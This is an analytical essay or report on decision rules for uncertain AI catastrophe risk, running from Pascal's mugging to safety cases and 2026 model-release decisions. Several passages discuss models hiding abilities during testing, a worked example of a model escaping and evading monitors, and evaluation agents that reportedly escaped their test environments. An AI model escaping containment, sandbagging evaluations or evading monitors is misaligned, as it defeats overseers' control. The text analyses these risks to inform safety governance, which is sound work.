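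A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and much depends on P(X | not A). That term is the hardest to estimate, but nobody can justify ignoring it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

For AI, this matters most when a developer claims that the risk is very low. Suppose a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough, puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. There might be a 1% chance that the argument fails, perhaps because the model hid its abilities during testing, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about one in 10,000. Larger estimates change much less, and may fall. If an argument implies a 10% risk, but there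 is a 30% chance that it is wrong and the risk is only 1%, the overall risk is 7.3%.

A second argument helps if it would hold even if the first failed. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in 10,000. But arguments for the safety of AI systems often share premises. Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its behaviour can both mislead if the model can tell a test from real use. If there is a 0.5% chance that the tests mislead for this reason, adding more of the same kind can't bring the chance of a flaw below 0.5%. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the two teams repeatedly criticise each other's work.

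### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two chances cancel out. This is harder to argue when someone describes a particular way that an action could lead to an enormous outcome.

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem.

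The mugging succeeds because Pascal assigns the same probability however much the mugger promises. Earlier in the dialogue he is more careful, and thinks a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a larger promise doesn't help the mugger. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is harder to dismiss as a trick because it replaces the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic, though minute, chances that everyday actions will affect it.

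In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman describes a related problem in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Limited experience can't show exactly how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes and produces a "fat tail", in which probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse.

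The expected loss can depend heavily on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which adds $1 billion to the expected loss. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 100 times less likely, losses of $1 trillion and $10 trillion add $0.1 billion and $0.01 billion, and the total settles near $1.1 billion. If each tenfold increase makes it only five times less likely, those losses add $2 billion and $4 billion, and the total keeps growing with the largest loss the analyst includes.

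In Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite, because that unit would be worth so much to people who had almost nothing. Weitzman makes this value finite by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, but the result then depends heavily on the limit.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs very fat tails or very strong aversion to risk, and assumes that welfare can fall without limit. On that assumption, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10^-1,000,000. Nordhaus also notes that the worst outcomes are irrelevant to a policy if no policy can prevent them. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds that the theorem can be extended to the choice of policies, but agrees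 that its assumption about welfare is its weak point. With other plausible assumptions, the best policy depends much less on the tail, though the ethical question of how bad a catastrophe is remains.

Nordhaus suggests a practical test. An official setting building rules near an earthquake fault can plan first for earthquakes with a 1% yearly chance, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, and see whether the required distance from the fault stops growing. An AI developer could do the same with its safeguards. If the best safeguard changes every time the developer adds a rarer disaster, the decision depends on the part of the calculation with the least evidence.

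### Following the numbers or ignoring them

Some philosophers accept the strange conclusions. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* asks whether it is better to spend $2,000 on saving one life for certain or on research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. "Fanaticism" is the view that, however small the chance of winning a prize, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance better than a modest certain benefit.

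Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose a person will always accept a 1% smaller chance of success in return for a vastly larger prize. After 2,300 such trades, the chance is below one in ten billion. To avoid this, the person must at some point refuse an enormous gain because of a trivial drop in probability. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

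Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that fanaticism would require people to constantly pursue tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes.

Monton's rule of ignoring very small probabilities would stop the mugger, but it can mislead when applied to outcomes one at a time. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, yet each result is improbable enough to ignore. Likewise, if an analyst lists 500 separate routes to disaster, each with a one-in-100,000 chance, a rule that ignores anything below one in 10,000 will discard them all, although together they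 carry a risk of about 0.5%. Any cutoff should therefore apply to the total probability of catastrophe across all the releases a policy covers, rather than to each route or release separately.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason for the rule by arguing that evidence usually can't determine very small probabilities. This is often true, but it supports rounding down only when there is good reason to think the probability is tiny. An analyst who can't tell whether the probability is one in a billion or one in a thousand doesn't have good reason to think so.

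### When an AI decision has this structure

Most decisions about AI don't require an answer to this dispute. In the surveys described earlier, the median estimates of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster range from 0.38% to 10%. These estimates may be badly wrong, but they are far higher than one in a quadrillion. To dismiss the argument as a Pascal's mugging, a critic has to show that the probability is tiny.

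Even when the overall risk is large, an argument can still rest on a tiny probability, because a decision depends on how much an action changes the risk. An international agreement that halved a 4% risk would lower it by two percentage points. A small company that delays a weak model by a week might lower it by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that would save eight lives in expectation, which would seem to justify the delay, but nobody could know that the delay lowers the risk by one in a billion rather than raising it by the same amount, for example by helping a less careful competitor.

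Very large losses have the same effect. At $10 million a life, the deaths of everyone alive would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a delay costing $5 billion would break even if it lowered the probability of that loss by only about one in 16 million. No evidence could establish a change of that size, in either direction. Anyone who relies on such a calculation should check whether the case for delay still holds with a smaller loss, such as the $1 trillion in the earlier example. If it doesn't, they need a specific reason to believe that the delay helps more than it harms.

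### The unilateralist's curse

The errors considered so far are those of one decision-maker, but when several developers can each release a similar system, their errors combine. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful actions too likely, even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

Suppose five developers are considering a release that would be harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 20 developers, it is 88%. The outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement, however sensible the average one is. Historically, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, in 1859, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

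The curse is strongest when an action can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. Beneficial releases don't have a matching problem. If each of the five developers had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful, all five would hold back only once in 100,000 cases.

A developer can reduce the unilateralist's curse by asking why others have held back. Suppose a release is initially as likely to be safe as harmful, and each of the five developers independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. If one judges it safe and four judge it harmful, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful. Holding back is evidence only if the others made a judgement, since a competitor may not have a model ready. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, deferring to laws and holding a vote. If the five developers decided by majority, the chance that a harmful release goes ahead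 would be 0.9%, compared with 41% if any one of them could release alone.

These figures assume that the developers make independent errors, which is unlikely if they use similar tests. If they all relied on one test that misleads 10% of the time, they would all be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 10% with or without a vote. In an intermediate case, a shared test has a 5% chance of misleading everyone, and each developer makes enough separate errors to bring its own total to 10%. The chance that at least one releases is then about 28%, and the chance that a majority is wrong is about 5%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they make agreement among developers much less reassuring.

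Biased errors are a separate problem. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that optimism makes wrong releases more likely even when there is only one developer, and that the curse can sometimes offset excessive pessimism. Developers who profit from releasing are more likely to be too optimistic.

The curse also applies in reverse, when one actor can block something that needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Similarly, a beneficial pause might work only if all five developers join. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the pause harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses and the pause fails.

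Deferring to the group isn't always wise either. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people acting alone have mostly done good, and Bostrom and colleagues, who propose such deference, concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would probably have opposed the leak. But past successes may be easier to remember than failures, and an employee who exposes a danger takes a very different risk from a developer that publishes a dangerous model.

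The same arithmetic applies to approvals within one company or agency. If five independent reviewers must all approve a release, and each is wrong 10% of the time, they let through one in 100,000 harmful releases but block 41% of good ones. Blocking that many good releases may be reasonable when the decision is whether to publish weights, but it is much harder to justify for a model that the developer could withdraw the next day.

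## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are poor

Sometimes the evidence allows a range of probabilities wide enough to change the decision, and nobody can narrow that range before the developer has to act. Philosophers, safety regulators and AI companies have proposed several rules for such cases. Most rely on something other than a precise probability, such as the worst outcome or a test score, and each works well only under certain conditions.

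### Maximin

Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose that fully releasing a model would bring a gain of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it is dangerous, while a restricted release would bring a gain of 90 if it is safe and 80 if it is dangerous. A decision-maker using maximin would choose the restricted release. Most people would agree without asking how likely the danger is, because restricting a safe model reduces the gain by only 10.

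Now suppose the restricted release would either gain 90 or lose 1, and shelving the model would yield 0 in either case. Under maximin, shelving it is the better choice, even if the chance of losing 1 is one in a million.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds on work by John Rawls to explain when maximin is reasonable. Decision-makers should use it if they meet four conditions:

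1. They have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A company's decision whether to withhold a model's most advanced hacking abilities from the public for a month might meet these conditions fairly well. A ten-year pause meets them badly, because someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about gains beyond the status quo, and because a long pause could itself end in disaster if a careless developer took the lead. If both options could end in catastrophe, maximin would favor the one with the slightly milder catastrophe, even if that catastrophe were a thousand times more likely.

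Deciding whether a disaster is realistic involves a rough judgement of its probability, so maximin doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. Requiring disasters to be realistic still helps check consistency. An analyst who takes loss of control seriously because someone has described a plausible way it could happen should apply the same standard to disasters caused by delay.

Maximin can also lead to bad results when people apply it to one decision at a time. A developer might refuse to run any experiment on a dangerous model because each one could go badly, and so never learn how to make such models safe.

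A milder rule gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. Suppose a release has a 99% chance of gaining 20 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, for an expected value of 9.8. A cautious decision-maker might weight the gain by the square of its probability, about 98%, which raises the weight on the loss from 1% to about 2%. The release is then worth about −0.3, so the decision-maker should decline it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk aversion is a better basis for precaution than an aversion to unknown probabilities. But the calculation still needs a probability, so it is little help to someone who has no idea of the odds.

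### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. In the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, applies this rule to serious or irreversible environmental damage and requires only cost-effective measures. The weak form is a good argument against waiting for an AI-assisted attack before doing anything to prevent one. It is much less useful for choosing between a better filter and a five-year pause, because it doesn't specify how much precaution to take.

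The strong form of the precautionary principle requires precaution whenever there is a possible threat, and makes whoever proposes an activity prove that it is safe. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two examples. Under the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities "should not proceed" unless their potential harms are fully understood. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the proponent and isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

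Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle's strong form is "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who followed it would have to block a new model because of its dangers and also allow it because of the dangers of delay. A restricted release carries some of both risks, so the principle would forbid that too.

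Defenders of the principle can limit it to realistic threats, but this doesn't help when there are realistic threats on both sides, as there often are with AI. They can also limit it to harms that people cause rather than fail to prevent. That would give a developer a reason to hold a model back, but only by ignoring patients who die for lack of a treatment. It is also unclear what this limit implies for a government deciding whether to stop someone else's release.

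*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single principle captures what people mean by precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation systems capture it better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. On this view, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular practice, such as staged access or a rehearsed shutdown, suits a particular model than to ask how precautionary an AI developer should be.

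Sunstein has also proposed narrower principles. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends taking precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Only the third is a reason to depart from expected value. The other two are reasons to apply it properly, so the principle is less radical than its name suggests.

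For irreversible harms, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends giving something up now to keep the option of preventing the harm later, when regulators know more. An AI developer does this when it sells access to a model instead of publishing the weights. The principle works best when keeping the option requires little sacrifice and waiting doesn't cause irreversible losses of its own. Otherwise, a regulator still has to decide how much the option is worth, which again requires at least a rough probability.

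### Numerical limits on risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

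Many industries use two limits in this way. If a risk falls between them, the company must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Limits on the probability of accidents that kill many people vary widely. Under a British limit on transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability of one in 10,000 is unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion for the same number of deaths, which is 100,000 times stricter. Other industries therefore have no common limit for an AI regulator to copy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

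Numerical limits work best when engineers can calculate the risk from evidence about a system's parts. Nobody could confirm an aircraft failure rate of one per billion flight-hours just by flying, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components and add backups. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

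If a regulator applied the UK nuclear limits to human extinction, which would kill every member of the public, its decision would depend on which group of forecasters it believed. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 0.005% a year. That falls between the two limits, so development could continue if developers reduced the risk as far as practicable. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance, or about 0.04% a year, which is roughly four times the level that is unacceptable for a nuclear plant.

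A rough estimate can be enough if it is far from the limit. In Righetti's model of biological attacks, a future AI system raises the yearly probability of an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths by about 0.9 percentage points. That is 90 times the British limit for a transport accident with 1,000 deaths. Even if Righetti overestimated the increase tenfold, it would still be nine times the limit. A developer of such a system would have a strong reason to add safeguards even without a better estimate.

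Koessler and colleagues recommend using numerical risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how its systems could cause harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit without further safeguards. It would then test each new model for those abilities, which is easier than estimating each model's risk.

Under this proposal, the risk limits would inform decisions without determining them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. If an estimate exceeded a limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax given the estimate, if it had good reason to distrust that estimate. This flexibility is sensible when estimates are poor, but it lets a company explain away results it doesn't like.

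The main advantage of a limit is that the company sets it before knowing the result, so it can't later decide that a risk is acceptable just because it wants to release the model. But it can still get the risk under the limit by producing a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the total.

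A company could also evade limits by dividing a risk into smaller pieces, much as an analyst can ignore a large risk by discarding its parts one at a time. A combined limit is harder to evade. US rocket launches once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, which were later replaced with a combined limit of one in 10,000.

AI companies have made little progress on numerical risk limits since 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states a fully quantitative risk tolerance. OpenAI specifies how many deaths or how much economic loss counts as severe harm, but not what probability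 of such harm it would accept.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk, and that they measure marginal risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative and says that terms such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise to enforce consistently. Anthropic now promises to quantify risk across all its deployed models in its Risk Reports. These estimates would limit releases only if the company also said in advance what level of estimated risk would stop one.

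### Capability thresholds and the "cannot rule out" rule

Capability thresholds let developers act on something they can test when they can't estimate the probability of harm. But the danger also depends on conditions outside the model, such as the number of attackers. Suppose a model gives each attacker a 1% chance of success. With ten attackers a year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, but with 300 it is about 95%. The model has the same abilities in both cases, so a capability threshold gives the same result.

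Testing a model's abilities is also difficult, and a "cannot rule out" rule determines what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, stronger safeguards applied if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. The company therefore had to produce evidence to avoid the safeguards, whereas under an ordinary threshold evidence would be needed to impose them. This shifts the burden of proof much as the strong precautionary principle does, but the consequence is specified safeguards rather than a ban.

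Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside testers also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

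Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was past the threshold, and the planning trial described earlier had not settled the question. The company had decided to prepare the safeguards before it was sure it needed them, partly so that it could find and fix problems with them. It was confident that Opus 4 didn't need the next, stricter level of protection. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

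The new safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, included separate AI systems called classifiers. These monitored users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, it limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which would slow a thief copying a large model and give staff more time to notice.

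For users, the main drawback was that the classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic and offered exemptions to vetted organisations. It described the extra computing cost as moderate. In an earlier paper on the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported that an experimental version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These drawbacks are small compared with withholding the model from everyone.

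Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026 the evidence was still inconclusive, so the decision can't be counted as either a false alarm or a catastrophe averted. It was reasonable given what Anthropic knew in May 2025, mainly because the precaution had few drawbacks and could be reversed.

The case for the rule depends heavily on what it triggers. Being unable to rule out that a model is past a danger threshold can justify safeguards without justifying a pause. Suppose a model past the threshold would cause expected losses of $2 billion a year, and safeguards would prevent half of them. If the safeguards cost $100 million a year, they are worthwhile whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the model is past the threshold. A one-year pause that costs $5 billion is not worthwhile even if the model is certainly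 past it.

A developer that writes its own rule can also change what the rule requires. Anthropic, for example, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers earlier in the same month that it released Opus 4. It may have had good reasons, but a company facing expensive safeguards has an incentive to find them, so outsiders should look especially closely at changes made shortly before a release.

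The rule also triggers more often as models outgrow the tests. Suppose one new model in ten is past a threshold, and that these models pass a test of dangerous abilities 95% of the time. While the test is hard, models below the threshold pass it only 20% of the time. The rule then triggers for 27.5% of new models, and about a third of those are past the threshold. Once weaker models pass 90% of the time, the rule triggers for 90.5% of new models, and only about one in ten of those is past the threshold. Because that is almost the same proportion as among all new models, triggering the rule then provides almost no evidence of danger.

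Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, even though the company's policy did not require one. This is a sensible response when tests stop being informative, because the company can examine how harm would occur and what would prevent it instead of arguing about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

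Harder tests would also help. The "cannot rule out" rule gives developers some reason to build them, since a convincing test could let them avoid unnecessary safeguards. But a developer that already has cheap safeguards in place may prefer not to pay for a test that could show it needs expensive ones.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular setting, so a case that covers one use of a system may not cover another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) encouraged AI companies to adopt safety cases and suggested that governments might use them to check compliance with future regulations. A safety case places a heavier burden of proof on the developer than a "cannot rule out" rule does, because the developer must not only add the prescribed safeguards but also show that the system is safe enough with them in place.

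A developer that wants to show that a training run is unlikely to cause harm outside the company might estimate a 10% chance that the model will try to escape, a 5% chance that it will succeed if it tries, and a 20% chance that monitors will fail to stop it in time if it gets out. The overall risk would be 0.1%. A critic might reply that a model skilled enough to escape would also be good at avoiding the monitors, so the chance that they fail is really 80%. The risk would then be 0.4%. Both sides may lack good evidence for their numbers, but stating each estimate separately lets the critic see which assumption to challenge.

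OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply this approach to frontier reinforcement learning runs. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main requirements. The safety case must cover the training methods meant to prevent misaligned behaviour, the isolation of the model from other systems, and real-time monitoring. Another member of the team then looks for flaws, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report, to which the people responsible for the run must respond.

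Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If OpenAI discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, it must activate a plan to pause all affected runs. The case's assumptions therefore have to remain true throughout training, not just when the run is approved.

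OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability brings complexity that the company may not have seen before. So for now, an AI safety case can't support the kind of numerical claim that an aircraft manufacturer makes about engine failure. It can still help find weak assumptions, as long as nobody treats a completed case as proof of safety.

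Even in aviation, a safety case can give false reassurance. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people preparing it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by assuming a model is safe and then collecting evidence that it is.

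The dissenting report is OpenAI's best protection against this, but it depends on employees feeling free to dissent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. Wang had helped lead the safety cases programme. They say the dismissals, and how OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a dissenting report by someone who fears for their job is weak evidence that a safety case has survived serious criticism. Outside reviewers with enough access to check the claims would make the safety case more credible.

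### Matching the rule to the decision

A developer can combine these rules. For example, it can use a numerical limit to set a capability threshold, apply the "cannot rule out" rule when tests are inconclusive, and write a safety case before proceeding. The table shows when each rule works best. It omits the strong precautionary principle, which can't guide a choice when every option carries a risk.

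| Rule | Quality of the probabilities | Reversibility | Cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Good enough to tell which side of the break-even point the truth is on | Any, if the estimated loss includes the value of lost options | Any, since the calculation includes it |
| Maximin | Too poor to use, though the threat is realistic | The harm is permanent and the precaution is not | Very low |
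| Weak precautionary principle | Incomplete | The harm is serious or irreversible | Low enough for the measure to be cost-effective |
| Sunstein's principles | Rough or missing | The harm is catastrophic or permanent, and acting now keeps later choices open | Low to moderate |
| Numerical limits | Good, or rough but far from the limit | Any, with stricter limits for larger harms | Moderate, or higher if the risk is far above the limit |
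| "Cannot rule out" rule | Poor, but tests still distinguish dangerous models from others | The developer can remove the safeguards later | Low |
| Safety case | Poor, but critics can check the main assumptions | The harm would be hard to undo, so the argument has to come first | Moderate, including time for outside review |

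## Deciding whether to release, restrict or withhold a model

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to handle three models they thought could be dangerous. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. OpenAI released Astra but restricted its strongest cyber functions, then shelved Astra's planned successor a few weeks later. The choices differed partly because of how each company expected harm to occur and partly because of which safeguards were ready.

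### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, but would let organisations that maintain important software use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic could instead have sold the model to everyone, kept it in-house, or waited to release it until it had finished safeguards that block the most dangerous answers. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

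Anthropic feared that a general release of Claude Mythos Preview would make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive. Its evidence was unusually direct, and much stronger than OpenAI's when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly always without human guidance. Some were in every major operating system and web browser, and one had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor. The flaws were in software already in use, so the remaining uncertainty was how many attackers would use such a model and how much damage they would do.

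Anthropic confirms in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that its safety framework did not require the restriction. Under the framework, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. A wave of cyberattacks could cost billions of dollars without meeting the framework's definition of catastrophic risk. The same attacks could be catastrophic under the definition Anthropic uses to comply with regulations, which includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Because the restriction was voluntary, no rule determined when it should end.

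Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, so holding the model back could reduce the risk only temporarily. It released a successor to the public nine weeks later. The company puts the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, or about $87 billion over nine weeks. If an unguarded release would have raised that by 1%, the restriction saved about $0.9 billion. Users might easily have gained more than that from nine weeks with a much better model, so the restriction was justified only if an unguarded release would have caused a larger rise in attacks, or some chance of a far worse one. Both were plausible in April, when software makers had not had time to fix the flaws such a model could find.

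### The head-start argument

Anthropic gave the model to partners instead of withholding it entirely, so that defenders would have a head start. This works only if defenders find flaws that attackers would otherwise have used and fix them before attackers get a similar model. Users then have to install the fixes.

Suppose defenders find 2,000 serious flaws, maintainers repair 100 a month, and attackers get a similar model after six months. Maintainers will have repaired 600 flaws by then, leaving 1,400 for attackers to look for. Doubling the repair rate would raise the number repaired to 1,200, but using a model that found twice as many flaws would leave it at 600. Attackers would also have reason to steal a long list of unrepaired flaws.

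Many of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the programme. It gave technical details only for some that maintainers had already repaired, including the one in OpenBSD. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, which conceals the flaw but lets the company prove later what it knew. Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on the repairs it could disclose. The best measure of the head start is the proportion of serious flaws repaired, rather than the number found. Even that proportion can understate success if maintainers repair the worst flaws first.

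Anthropic's lead over its competitors was short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and completed an attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and completed the attack in three of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a competitor was close behind. The lead lasted about three months at most, because GPT-5.5 came before GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July.

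Defenders' head start ends when attackers can freely use a comparable model, for example because someone has published or stolen its weights. A competitor's model doesn't end it if that model's safeguards hold. Anthropic relied on this distinction in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable 5 passes questions on some topics to a weaker model.

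The public therefore got most of the model's abilities after nine weeks, but not its strongest cyber functions. Anthropic still limited those functions to verified users on 30 November, when it opened Mythos 5.2 to US government security teams, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

At the repair rate in the example above, maintainers would have fixed only about 200 of the 2,000 flaws in those first nine weeks. If real repairs were similarly slow, the time was more useful for building safeguards than for fixing flaws. Those safeguards let Anthropic release the rest of the model and extend the head start.

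### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI faced a similar choice with Astra, but it had rules to follow because its framework covers cyberattacks. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so its framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

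OpenAI worried that criminals would use Astra and that Astra might attack someone without being told to. The company had recently experienced the second problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, though the company had deliberately lowered the safeguards.

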